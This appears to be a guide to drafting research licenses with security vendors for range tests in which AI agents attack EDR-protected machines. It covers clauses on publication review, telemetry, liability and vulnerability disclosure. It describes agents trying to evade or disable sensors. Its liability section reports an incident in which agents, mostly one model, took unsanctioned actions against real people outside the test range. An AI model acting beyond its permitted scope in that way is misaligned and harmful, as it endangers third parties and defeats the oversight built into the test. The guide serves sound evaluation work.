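No security vendor seems to have published a research license for AI range tests, so an assessor has to draft its own. The closest public examples are contracts between universities and the companies that sponsor their research, because those companies also want some control over results that the researchers want to publish.

The sample wording below is a starting point that a lawyer has to adapt to the vendor's terms and the governing law. In the samples, "Research" means the test plan attached to the license, "Range" means the simulated network, and "Run Data" means everything the product records there.

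### Whom to approach and what to send first

1. Ask the AI developer what the vendor may learn. The assessor needs written permission to share alerts, rough test dates and any flaws that the model finds in the product. Otherwise it could promise the vendor something that its access agreement forbids.
2. Find the vendor's staff who deal with test labs, and someone with authority to sign. AMTSO keeps a contact list for vendors and testers that add their own details, and they don't have to be members. Its definition of a tester is probably broad enough to include an AI assessor.
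3. Send a one-page summary together with a draft license. The summary should give the assessor's identity, the purpose, the number of machines, a window for the dates, any outside connections, and what the report will say about the product. It should leave out the model's name and the range's layout. A vendor that gets only a request for permission will probably reply with its own contract, and the assessor then has to argue against it line by line.
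4. Settle the purpose and publication clauses first. If the vendor refuses either, the assessor can try another product before spending months on the details.
5. Get both signatures before anyone downloads the software. Harvard Medical School's *Agreement Terms Quick Guide* (2024) tells faculty not to sign agreements themselves. An assessor needs the same rule for clicks, because downloading CrowdStrike's product counts as accepting its standard terms.

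The license signed before installation should state the purpose, override the standard terms, and cover access, where telemetry is sent, publication and liability. Staff can settle detection settings and support hours later in a schedule to the license, as long as they finish before the first run.

An assessor should refuse some concessions even if this costs it the product:

- A right for the vendor to approve the report, or a review period with no end date.
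- Vendor ownership of the results. UIDP's *Contract Accord 13* (2013), a guide from a partnership of universities and companies, describes "testing agreements" under which the company owns the data and publication needs both sides' consent. A vendor's lawyers may offer such a contract because the project looks like routine testing.
- A definition of confidential information that includes the results.
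- Payment, access or renewal that depends on a good result.
- Informal promises outside the contract. UIDP's *Contract Accord 3* (2019) advises researchers and companies against side agreements on the timing, review or content of publications. An engineer's email promising to wait until the vendor is happy could be one.
- A ban on reporting security flaws.

### Where the two sides are likely to start

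The vendor positions in this table are inferences from standard terms and from ordinary product tests.

| Clause | Assessor's preferred position | Vendor's likely position | Workable middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose and attacks | Any test of AI attackers | Evaluation of the product before a purchase | Attacks on range machines and the sensor, but not on the vendor's cloud |
| Override of standard terms | The license replaces every conflicting term | The standard terms prevail | The license replaces a numbered list of restrictions |
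| Contractors and AI agents | Anyone the assessor appoints | The assessor's employees | Named organisations; agents may touch the sensor but not the console |
| Range copies | No limit | Every machine counts | A limit on sensors running at once |
| Version and settings | A fixed version with the assessor's settings | The latest version with the vendor's settings | Recommended settings that the vendor has checked, and a log of every change |
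| Support during runs | Answers on request | Engineers in the range | A named contact and no intervention |
| Retention and deletion | No data leaves the range | The usual rights to reuse telemetry | Separate storage, no reuse before an agreed date, then deletion |
| Secrecy about the model | The vendor learns nothing | The vendor learns the model's name and sees transcripts | A code name and a promise not to identify the model |
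| Publication | No review | Approval of the text | A 14-day review, factual corrections and a printed response |
| Liability | Each side pays for its own negligence, up to a low cap | The assessor pays for all harm, without a cap | Each side pays for its own negligence, up to an insured cap |
| Termination and survival | No termination during the runs | Termination at will; all restrictions continue | 30 days to correct a breach; the right to publish continues |

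### Purpose, attacks and the standard terms

The purpose clause has to cover the whole test, including parts that would alarm a reader unfamiliar with the plan. It should mention attempts to disable the sensor, because general permission to "test" may not cover them. It should also state who benefits from the test, since CrowdStrike's internal-use limit excludes work for anyone but the customer and its affiliates.

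> The Assessor may use the Product to measure how AI agents attack computers in the Range, including attempts to evade, disable or remove the sensor. It may do so for its own benefit and for the benefit of the AI developer and the public. This permission does not cover the Vendor's cloud service or any computer outside the Range.

Excluding the vendor's cloud makes the test somewhat less realistic. A vendor might agree to set up a separate console for the test, but few would let an unreleased model attack a service that protects other customers. An assessor should probably concede this point early in return for a term it needs more.

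The override clause should list the standard terms it replaces by number. For CrowdStrike, the list would include the definition of Internal Use and the restrictions in Section 3.3 on competitors, circumvention, malware and benchmarking. The clause should also cover standard terms accepted later, because an engineer who installs an update during the tests may click to accept them again.

> For the Research, this Agreement replaces sections [numbers] of the Standard Terms. If the two conflict, this Agreement prevails, even if someone later accepts the Standard Terms by clicking, downloading or updating.

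### Access and the number of copies

Contracts define users as people or organisations, which excludes AI agents. An agent on a range machine may read the sensor's messages, try to stop the sensor and copy its files. The license should expressly permit the agent to do this. Otherwise the vendor could argue that the assessor had given an unauthorised user access, or that copying the files was a step towards reverse engineering.

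> The organisations in Schedule A may install, operate and view the Product for the Research, even if they sell security services. AI agents may interact with the sensor and read its files and messages, but may not use console accounts.

The vendor will want to approve each contractor, which is reasonable if the contractor sells a rival product. A time limit keeps the approval process from delaying the work. For example, the vendor could have five working days to object to a new contractor and give a written reason.

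For range copies, the simplest unit to license is the number of sensors running at once. In the earlier cost example, the assessor ran 1,200 machines at a time but created 3,660 in total. A clause that counts only the machines running at once avoids a dispute over how to count rebuilt machines.

> The Assessor may run up to 1,200 sensors at the same time. A machine that replaces a deleted machine does not need another license.

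### Settings and support during the runs

A vendor can't easily freeze a cloud service for one customer, so a promise of a fixed version may cover only the sensor. The assessor can ask for notice of changes and a promise that nobody will tune the product to this range.

> The Vendor will check the settings in Schedule B before the first Run and report every later change to the sensor or its settings. It will not create detection rules specifically for the Range. It will list any feature or setting that ordinary customers cannot get.

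The vendor's support staff can affect the result without meaning to. If its analysts see an attack on the account and isolate a machine by hand, the agent faces a human defender in that run but perhaps not in the next. The license should ban manual responses unless the test plan includes them.

> The Vendor will answer technical questions within one working day. Its staff will not intervene in a Run unless the attack threatens a system outside the Range. The Vendor will phone the Assessor's duty officer before suspending the Product, unless the delay would cause immediate harm.

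Engineers who help a great deal may expect to be co-authors. UIDP gives joint authorship as an example of when a company would want to approve or edit a publication. An assessor can thank the engineers in the report instead of making them co-authors.

### Telemetry and secrecy about the model

The license has to restrict how the vendor uses the data, starting with the first run, because a right to have the data deleted later doesn't undo what the vendor has already done with it.

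> The Vendor will store Run Data separately and use it only to support the Research until [date]. It will then delete the data, except for records that the Assessor releases to it in writing. The Assessor may keep its copy of all alerts and logs.

The last sentence protects the assessor in a later dispute, because CrowdStrike and SentinelOne claim ownership of the detections their products generate. The vendor will probably want an exception for real attacks. If it sees the same technique on a customer's network, it should be free to respond based on what it saw there.

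The vendor may be able to guess which model is under test, since an unusually capable attacker that appears three weeks before a major release has few possible sources. The license can restrict what the vendor does with that guess.

> The Vendor will not try to identify the AI model, will not disclose that the Research is taking place, and will not give Run Data to staff who develop or train AI models.

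The assessor should also accept as few of the vendor's secrets as possible. Harvard Medical School does not accept trade secrets and wants confidential information clearly marked, with a time limit on the duty to protect it. An assessor that has read a vendor's internal detection rules would find it harder to rebut a claim that its report draws on them. CrowdStrike made a similar claim against NSS Labs.

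### Liability when an attack leaves the range

AISI's July 2026 incident gives a vendor good reason to bring up liability in negotiations. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI noticed the activity through general security monitoring rather than a system that watched the runs. It terminated all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

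After this incident, an assessor can hardly argue that such behaviour is unforeseeable. But it shouldn't accept liability for everything an agent does, including harm that results from a fault in the vendor's own product. Harvard Medical School's position is that each party should be responsible for its own negligence, and that the school should not accept liability for acts outside its control. For a range, the license can state what careful conduct means:

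> The Assessor will block all outside connections except those in Schedule C, monitor every Run live, and keep a working way to stop it immediately. If an agent reaches an outside system, the Assessor will stop all Runs and tell the Vendor within four hours. Each party will pay for harm that its own negligence causes the other, up to [amount].

The four-hour limit is a judgment call. It gives the assessor time to find out roughly what happened and still warn the vendor quickly if its cloud service may be a target. The clause only divides losses between the assessor and the vendor. It would not bind an outsider, such as the maintainer of the open-source project that an agent attacked in July, and it gives nobody permission to attack a third party's systems.

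### Termination and what continues afterwards

A vendor that can terminate at will can stop the study as soon as the results look bad. Harvard Medical School asks for written notice and ideally 30 days to correct a breach before the other side may end an agreement. Thirty days would cover the testing phase of many studies, since the 122 runs in the cost example take less than three days. The vendor still needs to be able to act at once when an attack threatens real systems, but it can do so by pausing the study instead of ending the agreement.

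> Either party may end this Agreement if the other does not correct a serious breach within 30 days of written notice. The Vendor may pause the Product immediately to stop harm outside the Range. The Assessor's rights to keep Run Data and publish results continue after this Agreement ends, and no restriction in the Standard Terms limits them.

CrowdStrike's benchmark clause stays in force after its agreement ends. Without the last sentence of the sample, a vendor with such a clause could argue that the ban on publication returned when the research license expired.

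The license can't easily stop a vendor from refusing to renew it after a bad report. AMTSO's definition of fairness includes the ability to comment "without the fear of retribution", but it gives an assessor no right to buy the product. It is safer to agree at the start on a term long enough to test the next two or three AI models.

### Publication: four kinds of vendor control

| Control | What the vendor can do | Main risk for the assessor |
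|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stop the report for any reason | Only good results appear |
| Fixed review period | Read and comment until a set date | A delay of known length |
| Correction of factual errors only | Point out errors and supply evidence | Disputes over what counts as a fact |
| Printed response | Disagree in public, next to the result | Readers may believe a misleading response |

The last three work well together, and an assessor can offer all of them. The veto is the one to refuse, though it isn't always labeled as a veto. UT System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* tells the university's negotiators to look for "approval" and "prior written consent" and replace them with "review". It also tells them to check the confidentiality and data-ownership clauses, because either could remove a right granted by the publication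 clause.

Some contracts limit the veto. An old benchmark clause from the software company Novell, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of BENCHMARK TESTING Clause in Contracts*, requires consent "not to be unreasonably withheld". The assessor still can't publish while waiting for an answer, and may have to go to court to show that a refusal was unreasonable. The clause applies only to software developers and licensors and to those who test on their behalf. This would probably cover an AI developer's own team and a private assessor working for the developer.

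Universities usually accept a sponsor's review before publication if it has a deadline. Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) allows sponsors up to 30 days, with one 30-day extension if needed, and then publication proceeds. Sponsors may comment and check for their confidential information, but may not demand changes. Model wording from the National Academies gives the sponsor at least 45 days before submission. A template agreement described in the Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* allows 30 days for review and another 60 to deal with patents.

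An AI assessor should ask for a shorter review period than this. The longer periods in university agreements exist largely so that companies can file patent applications before a paper reveals an invention, but a detection rate rarely reveals anything the vendor could patent. Two weeks should be enough for the vendor to check the settings, compare the alert times with its own records and write a response.

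With a published policy like Harvard's, a negotiator also doesn't have to defend each refusal as a personal choice, and the vendor knows that its competitors will get the same terms. An assessor that plans several tests should publish its own review policy before it approaches the first vendor.

> The Assessor will send the Vendor the draft passages about the Product. Within 14 days, the Vendor may identify factual errors, with evidence, and mark any Confidential Information that it supplied. The Assessor will correct errors and remove that information, but otherwise decides on the text. If the Vendor does not reply in time, the Assessor may publish.

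> The Assessor will print an unedited response of up to 500 words from the Vendor, and may reply. The response may not include Confidential Information or details that would help an attacker.

A wrong version number or alert time is a factual error. The vendor's view that the range was unrealistic, or that the headline is unfair, belongs in the printed response. If the two sides can't settle a factual dispute within the 14 days, the assessor can publish its own finding and describe the dispute.

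The vendor's review should apply only to public release. Harvard protects its researchers' right to discuss results informally with colleagues while a sponsor reviews the paper. A government institute similarly needs to be able to brief ministers or warn the AI developer before the vendor finishes its review.

> The review period does not restrict confidential reports to the AI developer or public authorities.

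### From the final run to publication

In this example, the last run ends on 11 January 2027 and the license contains the 14-day review.

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | The final run ends; the assessor saves the logs, versions and settings |
| 18 January | 7 | The assessor finishes checking the alert times against the agent's actions |
| 25 January | 14 | The vendor receives the passages about its product; the AI developer reviews the passages about its model |
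| 8 February | 28 | The vendor's corrections are due |
| 11 February | 31 | The assessor sends the corrected passages, so that the vendor can finish its response |
| 15 February | 35 | The vendor's response is due |
| 17 February | 37 | The assessor publishes the report and the response |

This schedule is about twice as long as the 18 days AISI took to publish its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. The assessor could save time by agreeing with the vendor on the description of the product and its settings before the first run. The vendor would then have only the results to check, and seven days might be enough.

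Suppose instead that under the license the assessor will publish "after the Vendor has completed its review, which it will not unreasonably delay". The vendor receives the draft on 25 January, as before. On 22 February it asks for the full logs, and the assessor supplies them a week later. On 29 March the vendor reports that one setting differed from its recommendation and asks for a new test on the current version. The assessor finishes this test on 26 April and sends a new draft on 3 May, which starts another review. On 31 May, 140 days after the final run, the vendor's lawyers ask for more time.

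The vendor has not refused anything, and each request sounds reasonable by itself. The assessor would struggle to prove a breach, but the result is becoming outdated. Only about two months separated Irregular's September report on GPT-6 Astra from AISI's tests of its successor. A busy legal department could cause the same delay without any bad faith. To prevent such delays, UIDP recommends a limited review that does not restrict publication "through inaction".

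The license needs a separate limit on retest requests. A vendor has a fair claim to a retest if it has found a real configuration error, but not if it merely dislikes the score.

> If an error in the settings could have changed the main result, the Assessor will either repeat the affected Runs once or report the error with the result. A repeat does not start a new review period for the rest of the report.

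If the assessor does repeat the runs, it should publish both results. Otherwise readers can't tell how much the outcome depended on that setting.

### Naming the product or masking it

Testers often name products in ordinary product tests, whether or not the vendor cooperates. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight products, with version numbers, that the lab MRG Effitas tested. Only two of the vendors had formally chosen to take part, and Microsoft was not one of them. Prinos and Brush also named Defender in their study.

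A vendor may still ask the report to use a neutral label such as "Product A", and the assessor may have to agree to get the license. Customers then couldn't tell whether the weakness affects them, other researchers couldn't repeat the test, and readers couldn't check whether the vendor has a business relationship with the AI developer. The vendor also wouldn't face the kind of public pressure that made database vendors fix their products after the 1983 Wisconsin comparison.

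Readers could still learn how much a commercial defence slowed the model down. If the report mainly asks whether models are becoming more dangerous, a masked result is much better than none. The assessor should use the same label in every report so that readers can compare models.

Replacing the vendor's name with a label may not hide its identity for long. Purchase records, alert descriptions, screenshots or the list of servers the range is allowed to contact could identify the vendor. Even the name of a setting can be enough, as with CrowdStrike's "Extra Aggressive". Before promising to use a label, the assessor could ask two security analysts who don't know which product was tested to guess it from a draft.

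The vendor should have to decide before the first run whether it agrees to be named. If it can wait for the score, it will probably agree only when the results are good.

> The Assessor may name the Product and its version. If the Vendor requests a neutral label before the first Run, the Assessor will use one for 90 days after publication and may then name the Product. The Assessor may name the Product sooner if the Vendor mentions the result in public. The Assessor does not promise that others cannot identify the Product.

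The 90-day limit gives the vendor time to improve the product before its name appears. Some vendors will insist on permanent masking. An assessor could accept this for a first test, but a government institute should check beforehand whether freedom-of-information law would let it keep the name secret.

### Flaws that the AI finds in the product

Security flaws need their own clause because publishing the details before a fix exists could put every customer at risk. A security flaw is a programming error in the EDR sensor that an agent can use to switch the sensor off or gain control of the machine, as distinct from a gap in detection, which lets an agent get past the EDR without an alert.

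The usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and both then publish. The waiting period is typically 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*. Two disputes show how this procedure can fail when the parties have not agreed on terms in advance.

#### modzero and CrowdStrike, 2022

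The Swiss security firm modzero found a flaw in CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor in April 2022 and considered the overall risk very limited. According to modzero's *Ridiculous Vulnerability Disclosure Process with CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor* (2022), the firm asked CrowdStrike for a security contact on 4 June. CrowdStrike pointed to its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, and offered to enrol modzero in a private version if it signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement. modzero refused because it was the one providing the information. CrowdStrike then gave it an email address.

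modzero sent its report on 29 June. CrowdStrike replied that the firm had tested an unsupported version and that the problem did not occur on a current one. modzero asked for a 14-day trial to check this, but CrowdStrike refused and wrote on 5 July that the flaw did not appear to be valid. In August, modzero obtained a newer version elsewhere and found that it flagged the firm's demonstration code as malicious. It concluded that CrowdStrike had tried to fix a problem whose existence it denied, and published on 22 August.

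CrowdStrike does not seem to have hidden the problem from its customers. SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Discloses CrowdStrike Issue After ‘Ridiculous Disclosure Process’* reports that the company had alerted them on 8 July and credited modzero in the alert. CrowdStrike also traced the problem to Microsoft's installer and reported it to Microsoft on 12 August. It thanked modzero but did not answer the complaints about the process, and modzero's timeline records no message telling modzero that the assessment had changed.

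Like modzero, an assessor could easily lose its license after testing and be unable to check whether the vendor's fix works. The research license should keep a few sensors active until the assessor has tested the fix. It should also let the assessor report a flaw to a third company, because that company's software may be the cause.

#### The dispute over Microsoft Defender, 2026

In April 2026 a researcher using the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse published a flaw in Microsoft Defender, the first of several unpatched flaws in Microsoft products, as CPO Magazine reported. Microsoft said in *A shared responsibility* (2026), a statement dated 27 May, that nobody shared the details with the company before release. But Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, reports the researcher's claim to have told Microsoft first, and the allegation that,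 before the exploit code became public, Microsoft deleted the account used for reporting flaws.

Microsoft called such disclosures "never justifiable" in its statement and added that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many security researchers read this as a threat. On 1 June Microsoft said it had no intention of pursuing individuals for conducting or publishing security research, though it would still work with law enforcement when someone broke the law and harmed customers. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* reports that the researcher disputed this and suggested that Microsoft had already taken legal action.

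Microsoft was right to worry about its customers, because attackers used several of the flaws, including two in Defender. But its first statement was likely to also discourage people who follow the rules. Simpson cites a US government survey in which 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor. In the same survey, 92% said they took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, and 70% expected regular updates from the vendor. The dispute continued in September, when Kovacs (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, reported another Defender exploit and identified the researcher as a former Microsoft Germany employee.

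#### A clause for AI assessors

A bug bounty programme may forbid publishing a flaw until the vendor agrees, and submitting a report through the programme's website may count as accepting its terms. Staff should therefore report flaws only to the address in the research license, and the assessor should decline any reward that comes with secrecy terms.

The assessor should report a flaw in the product first to the vendor's security team, and tell the AI developer at about the same time because the developer's model can find such flaws. If the flaw could affect essential services, the assessor should also be free to tell a national authority such as the NCSC. The access agreement with the developer must permit these reports in advance. A report to the vendor can leave out the model's name, but the developer should not be able to delay a repair to protect a launch date.

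A 90-day disclosure deadline may be too long for flaws that AI can find. Critics cited by CPO Magazine call it outdated because models like Mythos could uncover hundreds of bugs within minutes, and someone else may find the same flaw with a similar model. But a vendor that receives dozens of reports at once may need more time to fix them. A fixed deadline with a shorter one for urgent cases is a reasonable compromise, and the assessor should confirm each flaw before reporting it so that the vendor doesn't waste time on false ones.

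> The Assessor will report confirmed flaws to [address] within two working days. It will withhold technical details for 90 days or until a fix is available, whichever comes first, and may warn users sooner if attackers are using the flaw. The Vendor will send an update every 14 days and keep ten sensors active until the Assessor has checked the fix. The Assessor may also inform the AI developer, affected suppliers and public authorities. No bug bounty or other confidentiality terms apply. The Vendor will not take legal action over research or reports that comply with this Agreement.

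The final sentence is worth requesting even from a vendor with a friendly public policy. Microsoft's June statement concerned "individuals", and a company can change a public statement more easily than a signed contract.

Suppose that, in the earlier timeline, the assessor confirms a flaw on 11 January and reports it the next day. The 90 days end on 12 April, but the assessor can still publish the main report on 17 February, with the takeover rate and a sentence saying that one attack route used a flaw the vendor is repairing. If that sentence would help attackers find the flaw, the assessor can leave it out and add it in April.

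### Checklist before the first run

- Someone with authority at the vendor has signed, and the license lists every standard term that it replaces.
- The AI developer has agreed in writing to what the vendor will see, including reports of flaws.
- The license names every contractor, and their staff have separate accounts.
- The order counts sensors in the same way as the license.
- The vendor has checked the settings, and the assessor has saved a copy.
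- A pilot has confirmed where the telemetry goes, and the vendor has confirmed who can read it.
- The assessor has tested the emergency stop, and both sides have a phone number that someone will answer at night.
- The vendor has chosen between its name and a neutral label.
- The review deadline is a number of days, and silence permits publication.
- Staff know where to report a flaw and which websites not to use.

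### What the published report should disclose

Readers need to know how the vendor and the AI developer could have influenced the result. Microsoft's .NET license, which Klass and Burger quote as a good example, already requires testers to publish dates and exact versions. An AI assessor should add its financial and contractual ties:

- **Funding:** who paid for the study, and whether the vendor or the AI developer pays the assessor for other work.
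- **Free or discounted licenses:** the number and approximate value, for example "1,200 licenses for one month, worth about $24,000 at the public price".
- **Vendor tuning:** who chose the settings, how they differ from the vendor's ordinary recommendations, and whether the vendor had earlier access to the model or the range.
- **Review rights:** who read the draft, for how long, what they asked the assessor to change, and what it changed.
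- **Missing features:** any protection that the assessor switched off or that did not work without an internet connection.
- **Support and interruptions:** any help from the vendor's staff during the runs, and any update, pause or suspension.
- **Repeated runs:** the reason for each repeat, with both results.
- **Withheld material:** whether the report omits a product name, a flaw or an attack method, and when the assessor expects to release it.
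- **Data sharing:** which records the vendor and the AI developer received, and whether they may reuse them.
- **Open disputes:** any disagreement about the facts at the time of publication. AMTSO (2020), in its compliance criteria for product tests, expects testers to publish clear and timely updates if a dispute continues after the report appears.
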